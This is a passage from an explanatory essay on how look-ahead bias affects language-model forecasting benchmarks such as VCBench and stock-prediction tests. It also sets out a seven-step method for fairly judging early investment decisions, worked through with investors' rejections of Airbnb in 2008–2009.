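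DeepSeek-V3.2 most likely did better than GPT-5.1 on the late-2024 questions because it had seen the answers. If the questions had been easy, GPT-5.1 should have done well on them too. DeepSeek-V3.2 also wasn't a better forecaster in general, because it did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 when neither model could have seen the answers.

This check depends on knowing when each model's training data ended. Li and colleagues give DeepSeek's cutoff as both December 2024 and January 2025, but *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) gives it as July 2024. If July is right, DeepSeek couldn't have learned the answers in training, and its good score needs another explanation. The score itself suggests a later cutoff, but using it to date the cutoff would be circular, because the cutoff is supposed to explain the score.

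### Hiding who the founder was

Instead of telling a model to ignore what it knows about a company, researchers can try to stop it recognising the company. Chen and colleagues did this for *VCBench*, which contains 9,000 profiles of founders, 810 of them successful. They prepared the profiles in several steps:

1. They kept only information from before the founder started the company.
2. They deleted the names of people and companies, along with places and dates.
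3. They replaced each university with its position in an international ranking, and the dates of each job with a rough length in years.
4. They merged 314 industry labels into 61 groups, each containing at least ten founders.
5. They asked language models to name the founders, kept the changes that made this harder without losing useful information, and removed founders whom the models had named at least twice.

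They then tested the profiles of 300 successful founders, using one model without web access and another that could search the web.

| Version of the profile | Founders named without web search | Founders named with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Before anonymisation | 17.2% | 77.0% |
| Final version | 1.3% | 15.1% |

The exact university rankings turned out to help hide founders' identities. The models often used the current ranking to identify a founder's university, but it had changed since the researchers' version, so they searched for graduates of the wrong university.

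When nine models predicted which founders would succeed, GPT-4o had the best overall score. Its precision was 29.1%, meaning that share of its picks were correct, and it found 16.2% of all the successful founders, or about 131 people. If it could name only 1.3% of the successful founders, as the model in the test did, it would recognise about 11. Unless GPT-4o was far better at naming founders than that model, recognition can't explain most of its correct picks.

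But a model might partly recognize a career without being able to name the founder. Chen and colleagues found no founders identified in the models' reasoning, although the Metaculus test showed that reasoning with no sign of recognition is weak evidence that none occurred. In their smaller trials, models were also about a third as likely to identify unsuccessful founders as successful ones. Even partial recognition of a profile would therefore be a clue that the founder had succeeded.

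GPT-4o's 29.1% isn't directly comparable with the 5.6% achieved by leading venture firms, because the base rates differ. In *VCBench*, 9% of the founders succeeded, compared with 1.9% of funded start-ups in general. When winners are rarer, a model with the same error rates makes fewer correct picks and slightly more wrong ones.

GPT-4o wrongly picked about 320 (3.9%) of the 8,190 unsuccessful founders in the sample. The next table applies the same rates to 9,000 founders with a base rate of 1.9%.

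| | *VCBench* sample (9%) | Ordinary start-ups (1.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| Successful founders | 810 | 171 |
| Successful founders picked | 131 | 28 |
| Unsuccessful founders picked | 320 | 345 |
| Precision | 29.1% | 7.4% |

At the realistic base rate, GPT-4o's precision would be 7.4%, which is much closer to the venture firms' 5.6%. Chen and colleagues warn against applying the sample's results to the real rate. They prefer to compare multiples of the base rate, which are 3.2 for GPT-4o and 2.9 for the leading firms. GPT-4o's multiple would rise to about 3.9 at the realistic base rate, so the correction doesn't remove its advantage. The correction assumes that the unsuccessful founders in the sample are typical, which may not be true of people with complete online profiles.

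Precision also depends on how selective a model is. DeepSeek-V3 was right about 59.1% of its picks but found only 3.0% of the successful founders. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 69.1% of them, but its precision was only 12.6%. At a base rate of 1.9%, precision would fall to about 22% for DeepSeek-V3 and 2.7% for Gemini. DeepSeek-V3 might then pick too few founders to fill an investor's portfolio, and Gemini's picks would be hardly better than random.

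Better disguises can't remove all of a model's hindsight about the period. The profiles still show the founder's industry and earlier jobs, and most of the companies started between 2010 and 2018. The training data of a model from the 2020s includes information about which industries grew in those years and which kinds of careers led to success. The model could therefore favour a founder in a booming industry without identifying her.

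A profile might describe an unnamed man who left a finance job in the mid-1990s to sell books online. Even if a model can't identify him as Jeff Bezos, it can draw on training data about how large online shopping became. An investor in 1995 had to guess that. Removing the industry from the profile would keep the model from using this information, but it would also remove something the investor could legitimately consider.

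In *DIALECTIC*, Bae, Malberg and colleagues (2026) left the company names in and controlled the dates of the information instead. They took start-ups that five venture funds had considered in 2021 and gave a language model descriptions, website text and search results from before the investment decision. The model wrote arguments for and against investing, criticised and improved them, and scored each company by comparing the best arguments on each side. The researchers counted a company as successful if, by September 2025, it had raised a further large round of funding, known as a series A, or a later round.

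This precaution reduced the sample to 259 companies, because more than 90% of the original companies lacked suitable dated records. It also controlled only what the researchers showed the model, a version of GPT-5 mini from August 2025. They gave it the companies' names, and it could have learned in training what had happened to some of them.

If the model remembered any outcomes, they don't seem to have helped it much. Its ranking of the 130 companies set aside for the final test scored 0.242, while a random ranking would score about 0.25, the share of companies that succeeded. Bae and colleagues say the system matches the precision of human investors, but the funds had backed only six of the 259 companies, two of which succeeded. Six companies are far too few to show how good the investors were.

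### Testing what a model remembers

A more direct check is to ask the model for the outcome while giving it nothing to reason about. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave the model Llama 3.3 only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date. They asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day, and told the model to answer "unknown" if it didn't recall. They then added together the probabilities that the model gave to "up" and "down":

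recall = P(up) + P(down)

A figure near 1 means that the model acts as if it knows the answer, and a figure near 0 means that it doesn't.

In July 2020 the photography company Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the company's name, ticker symbol and the date, the model put the probability that the shares went up at about 99.99%. If a researcher showed it the headline about the loan and asked it to predict the move, a correct answer would not be evidence of forecasting skill. Across all companies, recall fell almost to zero immediately after the model's training cutoff in December 2023.

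A model might remember an outcome without using it, so the researchers also checked whether recall made its forecasts better. They had the model judge from news headlines whether a share would rise, then fitted this equation:

return = a + b × forecast + c × recall + d × (forecast × recall)

If d is positive, the model's forecasts are more accurate for the days it remembers, which suggests that memory helps. On average, a one-step improvement in the forecast, such as from neutral to positive, went with a return 0.21 percentage points higher the next day. When recall was one standard deviation higher, this difference grew by 0.067 points, or about a third. The model's forecasts of companies' investment spending, made from transcripts of calls with investors, showed a smaller effect of the same kind.

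A positive d doesn't prove look-ahead bias, because the model's recall is probably best for dramatic days, when headlines may be more informative to any reader. Gao and colleagues point out that the effect disappeared after the training cutoff, but recall was then close to zero for nearly every company, which left little variation in recall from which to estimate an effect.

The test could show whether a model has memorized what happened to a named start-up. It would be less useful for anonymous profiles, because it wouldn't detect general knowledge of which industries grew.

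The most thorough solution is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. Benhenda tested three commercial models of this type, called Pitinf, whose knowledge stops in January 2020. He had them and three ordinary models trade five large technology stocks during six months of 2021 and six months of 2024. The ordinary models had probably read about 2021. By his dates, training ended in December 2023 for the two Llama models and in July 2024, the month the 2024 test began, for DeepSeek. The table shows how far each model's return was above or below that of buying and holding the five stocks, in percentage points.

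| Trader | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, smaller version | +13.8 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1, larger version | +19.3 | +4.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 |
| Largest Pitinf model | +6.0 | +7.3 |
| Random trading | −13.9 | −24.2 |

The ordinary models lost most or all of their advantage in 2024, when by Benhenda's dates they could remember few or none of the results, while the Pitinf models did about equally well in both periods. This fits look-ahead bias, but the evidence is weak. Random trading, which involves no memory, also did 10.3 points worse in 2024. With only five stocks and two short periods, luck could explain much of the ordinary models' decline. Benhenda calls the work a proof of concept and recommends testing more stocks and periods.

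Newer models have since replaced the ordinary models used in all these tests. A newer model may be better at following an instruction to ignore later events, but its training data also covers more of them. In the Metaculus test, the reasoning models forecast better when the answers weren't in their training data, but they were worse at ignoring answers that probably were. Researchers therefore have to measure look-ahead bias again for each new model.

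To judge Google's chances in 1998 without hindsight, a model would have to be trained only on text written by then. Far less digital text exists from that period than from today, and some web pages have been edited since the date they carry. Gao and colleagues mention a recent model trained on a trillion tokens of text selected by date. It has 4 billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading models. A model limited to text from 1998 or earlier would probably be weaker still. If it rated Google as unremarkable, researchers would have to work out whether the text lacked evidence of Google's promise or the model had failed to detect it.

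## How can an early judgement be checked against what was known then?

To check an early judgement fairly, a researcher has to reconstruct the choice the judge faced and the evidence available at the time, then look at the judge's other decisions. The seven steps below follow that order and include a common mistake at each step. The example is Airbnb, a website where people rent out rooms and homes to travellers. Many investors turned it down in 2008 and 2009, and some of their emails survive.

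### Step 1: Turn the claim into a dated question

"Investors should have seen that Airbnb would be huge" is too vague to check. A researcher could instead ask how likely it was, on 26 June 2008, that within eight years Airbnb would raise more than $500 million, or be sold or go public at a value above that. This is roughly how Chen and colleagues define success, so a base rate exists. Airbnb passed the mark by June 2015, when it raised $1.5 billion in one round. The same question for 21 February 2009 has a different answer, because more evidence existed by then.

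The common mistake is to include the real outcome in the question. Tremendous (2024), a blog by an angel investor (someone who puts their own money into young companies), reviews the refusals to find where each investor went wrong. It says the stake they turned down would now be worth about $5 billion. One investor thought the market was too small, but according to the blog, looking at hotels would have shown how big the opportunity was. However, most small websites are related to some large market, and most of them never take it over.

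One way to test a criticism is to ask whether it would still be fair if Airbnb had failed. The blog's harshest criticism is of two investors who never answered an email introduction from someone they knew. This criticism passes, because ignoring the email would have been just as rude if Airbnb had closed in 2009.

### Step 2: Collect dated records and rank them above recollections

In July 2015 Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, published five rejection emails from 2008 with the investors' names removed. In his account, which Loeb (2015) quotes in *Airbnb's CEO*, a friend, Michael Seibel, introduced the founders to seven prominent investors on 26 June 2008. The founders wanted to sell 10% of the company for $150,000, valuing it at $1.5 million. Five investors refused and two didn't reply. White's *Unicorns get rejected too* and Quartz's *The rejection letters of early-round investors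 who passed on Airbnb* report the same terms but also rely on Chesky's post. The terms therefore come from one person writing seven years later, though he still had the emails.

Five investors turned Airbnb down in short emails. Two said it was outside the markets they covered, and a third had been unavailable for a call and didn't go ahead. A fourth wrote that the market "did not seem large enough for our required model". The fifth had "always struggled with travel as a category". Hackett (2015), in *7 investors who must definitely regret rejecting Airbnb*, calls the emails mostly reasonable.

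These investors had very little information. Around the time of the 2008 SXSW festival in Texas, the design magazine Core77 described the site as a way for people to rent out a spare room or an airbed during big conferences, with a little over 40 hosts and guests using it at the festival. The founders launched a fuller version that August. By September it took online payments, offered places in more than 350 cities and had almost 100 listings in New York, according to swissmiss' *AirBed&Breakfast* (2008). Using those figures to judge an investor who replied before the launch relies on information the investor did not have.

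Doubts about the size of the market were therefore reasonable. Chesky says, "I'm sure we didn't look very impressive at the time." The two investors who kept to their chosen markets made no forecast about Airbnb, and judging their rule would require a list of all the companies it excluded. The objection to travel is the weakest, because its writer conceded that travel was one of the biggest categories of online shopping and said only that "for some reason" the firm hadn't been able to get excited about it.

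Fred Wilson of Union Square Ventures, a New York venture firm, had more information to judge from. Airbnb joined Y Combinator at the start of 2009, and the programme's co-founder, Paul Graham, tried to persuade Wilson to invest. *Subject* (Graham, 2011) reproduces their emails from 23 January to 21 February 2009, with one sentence removed.

Graham told Wilson that Airbnb could be as big as eBay. He said that the founders were in New York meeting their hosts, that Airbnb had won a poll among the start-ups in its Y Combinator group "by a landslide", and that professional landlords had begun to use the site. He also had a reason to praise the company, because Y Combinator had bought 6% of it for $20,000, according to Moguldom.

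Two junior members of Wilson's firm were enthusiastic, but the three "old guys" didn't understand the appeal. On 17 February Wilson doubted that Airbnb could take on hotels, though he added, "I could be wrong." He thought that short-term rooms, second homes and bed and breakfasts together made "a pretty big opportunity". On 21 February he pointed out that many of Airbnb's hosts also advertised on rival sites. He wrote that he was interested but "still in the gathering data phase".

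Both of Wilson's objections were reasonable. If hosts list their rooms everywhere, travellers have less reason to prefer one site. There was also little growth yet. Graham recalls in *The Airbnbs* (2020) that Airbnb had no growth when he interviewed the founders, and that the small rise in late January could have been random. Airbnb's fees were $460 in the first week of February, $897 in the second and $1,428 in the third. Chesky emailed Graham these figures on 22 February, one day after Wilson's last published email. They would count against Wilson's judgement if he saw them and still declined, but the published emails stop too early to tell.

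Wilson gave his own account two years later in a blog post, AVC's *Airbnb* (2011). He remembered Airbnb as a marketplace for air mattresses on people's floors, and wrote that his firm "couldn't wrap our heads around" these as the next hotel room. He called this the classic mistake of looking at what founders are doing instead of what they could do. But his earlier emails show that he had thought about second homes and bed and breakfasts. The post also leaves out the rival sites.

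Airbnb was growing very fast when Wilson wrote about his mistake. Fortune (2011) reported that April that the company had booked nearly 2 million nights, twice the total in late February. Wilson had no obvious reason to make himself look bad, but he could still have remembered his mistake as simpler than it was. The common error at this step is to trust a recollection because it admits a mistake.

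### Step 3: Build a reference class that includes the failures

The fair comparison for Airbnb is with every young online marketplace of the time, most of which are hard to find now. People commonly make the mistake of comparing a new company with famous ones. Graham compared Airbnb with eBay, and Wilson compared it with Etsy, a successful marketplace for handmade goods.

The emails and blog comments mention two other versions of the idea. Wilson wrote that his friend Mark Pincus had had a similar idea a few years before. Under Wilson's 2011 post, a reader says he came across Airbnb in late 2008 and immediately saw its potential. He spent three months building a European copy, and a couple of weeks after the launch he sold its web address to someone who made a large offer. He was right about the idea, but his site didn't become a great company.

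Without a full list of marketplaces, the best available figure is the 1.9% base rate for funded American start-ups. That rate comes mostly from later years, and Airbnb, unlike those start-ups, had raised nothing from outside investors in June 2008. Investors presumably fund the companies they like best, so 1.9% is probably too high for a company that many of them had refused.

Other problems affect the rate itself. Chen and colleagues warn that their data cover technology companies and well-known founders better than others, and that companies founded later had less time to succeed. The uneven coverage could make the rate too high for start-ups in general, and the shorter time could make it too low.

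By February 2009 Airbnb was in Y Combinator, which put it in a reference class with better odds, since 3.2% of the programme's companies reach the same mark. But that figure comes mostly from later years, when the programme was much better known.

### Step 4: Show the file to outcome-blind judges

The next step is to mix the Airbnb file with files of about the same length on similar companies from the same months, and have outcome-blind judges estimate a probability for each. If the judges see only Airbnb's file, they will guess that there is something special about it.

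People commonly overlook that a company can still be recognisable after its name is deleted. When Chen and colleagues removed only the names from founders' profiles, GPT-4o's precision was 45.8%, compared with 29.1% on the fully disguised versions. They suspect that most of the difference came from recognition.

Airbnb is very hard to disguise. In 2008 its founders paid their bills by selling cereal in boxes named after the presidential candidates, including 500 boxes of "Obama O's" at $40 each. Anyone who knows this story will recognise the company. But leaving it out removes a sign of the founders' determination, which impressed Wilson so much that he kept a box in his conference room. Even with every detail changed, a judge today knows that millions of people rent rooms from strangers.

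Judgements that people made before the outcome are the best substitute. The poll that Graham mentioned is especially useful because it compared Airbnb with other start-ups at the same stage. He said that earlier polls had predicted success "much better than random", but gave no figures. If winning the poll tripled the odds of success, a winner's chance would be about 9%, compared with 3.2% for Y Combinator companies. If Graham's impression of the earlier polls was wrong, the chance would stay near 3%.

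### Step 5: Compare the probability with the price

An investor who buys 10% of a company rarely still owns 10% when it succeeds, because the company sells new shares along the way. Tremendous says an early investor usually loses about half of their stake to this dilution, which would leave 5% of Airbnb. At a $500 million exit (a sale or stock market listing), 5% would be worth $25 million, about 167 times the original $150,000. The investor would break even on average if the chance of such an exit was one in 167, or 0.6%.

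Breaking even after ten years is a poor result. The chance that an investor needs is

required chance = price × (1 + yearly return)^years ÷ value of the stake at exit

At 20% a year for ten years, $150,000 has to grow about 6.2 times, to $929,000. Dividing this by $25 million gives 3.7%.

The 1.9% base rate is above the 0.6% chance of success needed to break even but below the 3.7% needed to return 20% a year. At 1.9%, the investment would return about 3.2 times its cost on average, or 12% a year. An investor content with 12% could therefore have bought on the base rate alone. One who required 20% needed evidence that Airbnb was about twice as likely to succeed as an ordinary funded start-up.

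The size of the exit makes a large difference:

| Value of the company at exit | Value of a 5% stake | Chance needed to break even | Chance needed for 20% a year over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $5 million | 3.0% | 18.6% |
| $500 million | $25 million | 0.6% | 3.7% |
| $5 billion | $250 million | 0.06% | 0.37% |
| $85 billion | $4.25 billion | 0.004% | 0.02% |

The last row uses Airbnb's approximate value on its first day on the stock market in December 2020, according to Business Insider. The common mistake is to judge the refusals by this row. Doing so implies that a one in 4,600 chance was enough to justify investing, and by that standard an investor should have invested in almost any start-up on the same terms.

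Ignoring very large exits is also wrong. Suppose that 49 of every 50 successful companies are worth $500 million and the other is worth $50 billion. The average success is then worth about $1.5 billion, and the chance of success needed to earn 20% a year falls to about 1.2%. This is below the base rate, so buying becomes the better choice. A sensible decision therefore depended on how often such exits happen, and investors in 2008 had little evidence about that. The calculation also treats every exit below $500 million as worthless, so counting smaller successes would add some value.

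Union Square Ventures made a rough estimate of how big Airbnb could get, according to Andrew Parker, who attended the meeting with Wilson and describes it in The Full Ratchet's podcast *Investor Stories 29*. The firm started from the cheaper end of the bed and breakfast market and guessed that Airbnb might handle $100 million of bookings within three or four years. Airbnb kept about 11% of each booking, so its revenue would be $11 million, or $20 million at most. The firm decided that this was too small for a venture firm.

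Parker now calls this reasoning "idiotic", because Airbnb created a new market instead of taking part of an old one. But the decision followed from the estimate. A company with $20 million in revenue might sell for $100 million, and the first row of the table shows how likely that outcome would have to be to justify investing, even at the June 2008 price. The estimate was weak because it gave one likely outcome and left out the small chance of a much larger one. Wilson's email about second homes suggests that he had considered such an outcome, so Parker's recollection may also be too simple.

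By spring 2009 the evidence for Airbnb was better than in June 2008, but the price had probably about doubled. Sequoia Capital paid $585,000 that April for what became about 58 million shares, roughly a tenth of the company when it went public. If dilution had halved the stake by then, Sequoia originally bought about 20%, which would value Airbnb at around $3 million. At that price, an investor who wanted a 20% annual return from a $500 million exit needed a 7% chance of success.

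Sequoia Capital's *Airbnb IPO* says that Airbnb had 2,500 listings and 10,000 registered users when the firm invested, and that "you had to squint very hard" to see its promise. Sequoia's profile *Brian Chesky* gives 1,000 listings at the first meeting, a month earlier. Either the number more than doubled in a month or one of the figures is wrong.

An accurate objection to an investment is not always a good reason to refuse it. Reid Hoffman invested in Airbnb for the venture firm Greylock in 2010, although his colleague David Sze had warned him about political opposition and badly behaved guests. Sze later told him, "You were absolutely right and I was wrong." Hoffman answered that the risks Sze had named "were all accurate", but that the possible return was large enough to justify them. If Sze made a mistake, it was in judging whether the price made up for the risks.

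### Step 6: Score the judge on every recorded call

One famous call isn't enough to measure a judge's skill, as the Brier score shows. A judge who gave Airbnb a 2% chance of success scores (1 − 0.02)², or 0.96, which is close to the worst possible score of 1. A judge who gave it 20% scores 0.64 and looks better.

Suppose that each judge gave the same figure to 100 companies, of which two succeeded. The first judge's average is (2 × 0.9604 + 98 × 0.0004) ÷ 100, or 0.0196. The second judge's is 0.052, which is much worse, because she was far too hopeful about the 98 companies that failed and were forgotten. People commonly make the mistake of grading judges on the famous call alone, which here would rank the second judge above the first.

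The first judge is also perfectly calibrated, since she gave every company a 2% chance and 2% of them succeeded. But identical forecasts are useless for choosing between companies, and anyone who knows the base rate can do as well. Calibration shows only that a judge's probabilities are about right on average. An investor also needs to give higher probabilities to the companies that go on to succeed than to those that fail.

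The Brier score combines the two abilities:

Brier score = calibration error + base rate × (1 − base rate) − discrimination

Calibration error and discrimination are both calculated by grouping the companies by the forecast they received. Calibration error is the squared difference between each group's forecast and its actual success rate, and discrimination is the squared difference between each group's success rate and the overall base rate. Both are averaged over all the companies. The middle term is 0.0196 here, whoever makes the forecasts.

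| Judge | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 2% for all 100 companies | 0 | 0 | 0.0196 |
| Says 20% for all 100 companies | 0.0324 | 0 | 0.0520 |
| Says 10% for ten companies and 1.1% for the other 90, with one winner in each group | 0 | 0.0007 | 0.0189 |
| Says 100% for both winners and 0% for the rest | 0 | 0.0196 | 0 |

Three of these judges are perfectly calibrated, but their ability to pick companies ranges from none to perfect. The third judge has a valuable skill, since her ten favourites succeed nine times as often as the other companies, but her score is barely better than the first judge's. She would need about 1,900 forecasts before the gap between their scores was twice its standard error, and few investors will record that many.

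A judge can get useful results sooner by also forecasting more common events, such as whether a company will raise more money within two years. If about half the companies do, a few dozen forecasts can reveal a large difference in skill. Skill at predicting funding rounds is much easier to check, but it doesn't prove that someone can spot the next Airbnb.

Nobody can use this method to score the investors who refused Airbnb. Chesky removed their names, so their other decisions can't be looked up, and Wilson's emails contain no probabilities. Graham's comparison with eBay is just as hard to score without knowing how many other start-ups he praised as highly. Wilson made a clearer forecast in March 2011, when he was "pretty sure" that Airbnb would become a billion-dollar business. He was right, but by then he could see how fast it was growing. His forecast is also hard to score because "pretty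 sure" could mean 70% or 95%.

### Step 7: Report a range

The evidence about Airbnb is too thin for a single figure, but a reasonable range for June 2008 is about 0.5% to 4%. The low end accounts for Airbnb's lack of outside money and repeated refusals from investors. The high end is about twice the base rate, in case the founders' determination and the novelty of the idea raised Airbnb's chances that much.

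For 21 February 2009, the range might be 2% to 10%. The starting point is Y Combinator's 3.2%, which a researcher would lower if they gave weight to the rival sites or raise if they trusted the poll. These ranges are judgements, and another researcher might choose somewhat different ones.

At the June 2008 price, an investor needed Airbnb to have a chance of success of between 0.6% and 3.7%, depending on the return they wanted. This is almost the same as the range for Airbnb's actual chances, so investing and declining were both defensible. In February, a required chance of 7% would also fall inside the range, though the price is uncertain.

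The common mistake is to report only the end of the range that fits the outcome. A critic who knows that Airbnb succeeded will be drawn to 10%, and someone defending the investors will be drawn to 0.5%. Having two people make separate estimates and publish both helps. Even at 10%, Airbnb had a nine in ten chance of missing the $500 million mark.

### Evidence that is missing

Venture firms sometimes publish the memos in which they argued for an investment, but seldom the ones for investments that failed. Because the memos are dated, the memo for a successful company can show what the firm expected and what worried it at the time. To judge whether the firm's reasoning was good, a reader would need every memo it wrote in a particular year, because the memos for its failures may contain the same arguments.

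Bessemer's list of missed investments and the Airbnb emails also have this problem. Graham wrote in 2011 that hundreds or even thousands of similar conversations between investors were going on, but that he had never seen one published. He published this one because Airbnb was doing well. If it had failed, Wilson's doubts about hotels and rival sites would probably have stayed private, even though he had been right.

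Even a complete set of refusals would be hard to interpret, because investors turn companies down for reasons unrelated to the companies' chances of success. Parker says a venture investor makes only one or two investments a year. Suppose an investor sees 500 start-ups in a year and backs two. At the 1.9% base rate, nine or ten of the 500 will succeed, so even an investor with perfect foresight would have to refuse at least seven of them.

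The size of the fund matters too. A firm that invests $300 million in 30 companies puts about $10 million into each. If it had bought all of Airbnb's $150,000 offering and the company had reached $500 million, it would have received $25 million, only 8% of the fund. The investment might also have taken as much work as a much larger one. The investor who wrote about a "required model" may have meant something like this. Quartz notes that it is hard to tell from the emails why the investors really refused.

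Lists of a company's shareholders also leave out people who wanted to invest and couldn't. According to NextShark's *Airbnb Screwed Over The Only Investor Who Believed in Them*, the angel investor Paige Craig agreed in September 2008 to invest $250,000 in Airbnb at a valuation of $2 million to $2.5 million. He says Chesky then told him Y Combinator was taking the whole round. Craig also says many more investors had refused than the seven Chesky listed.

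Craig told this story from memory in 2015, and some details are puzzling. Y Combinator's $20,000 for 6% valued Airbnb at about $333,000, a sixth or less of the price Craig says he offered. Founders with maxed-out credit cards might still have preferred Y Combinator's advice and contacts to his money. The dates also don't match well. Craig puts the decision around the start of October, but Graham's account implies that he interviewed the founders in about November. If Craig's story is right, he judged Airbnb better than almost anyone that year, but the company's list of shareholders doesn't show it.

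An early record can also preserve a first impression that the person later abandoned. Hoffman first thought Airbnb didn't sound interesting at all, because someone had described it to him as renting out couches. Jeff Jordan, another of its later backers, first thought that sleeping in a stranger's home was his "worst nightmare". He told Fortune (2019) that a presentation by Chesky turned him from a cynic into a believer in 30 minutes. An email written by either man before he changed his mind would have made him look like someone who missed Airbnb.

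### What to write down today

A few minutes of writing at the time of a decision can prevent most of these problems. For each company, an investor should record:

- **The question and the deadline.** For example, "Will this company be worth more than $500 million by the end of 2034?"
- **A probability for it, as a number.** It helps to add one or two forecasts that will be settled sooner, such as whether the company will raise more money within two years.
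- **The price.** This includes the size of the stake, the expected dilution and the return the investor requires.
- **The evidence.** Websites change and founders update their presentations, so the investor should save copies and note what she didn't have time to look at.
- **The decision and the real reason for it.** "I think it will fail", "it costs too much", "it is too small for our fund" and "I have no time this month" are very different reasons, but a polite refusal can make them look the same.
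- **What would change her mind.** This makes it possible to check later whether she noticed when it happened.

She should do this for every company she considers, including those she rejects within a minute. One line is enough for most, as long as it includes a probability. She should keep the notes somewhere that saves old versions, so that any later edits are visible.

On 21 February 2009, Wilson might have written: "I give Airbnb a 4% chance of passing $500 million by 2017, and a 30% chance of exceeding $10,000 a week in fees by August. I'm not investing yet, because hosts also list elsewhere. I'll look again if fees double within a month." These figures are invented, but a real note like this would have let anyone check in August whether he was too cautious about Airbnb's growth. On 22 February, Chesky reported by email that weekly fees had tripled since the start of the month, which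 would have met Wilson's condition for looking again.
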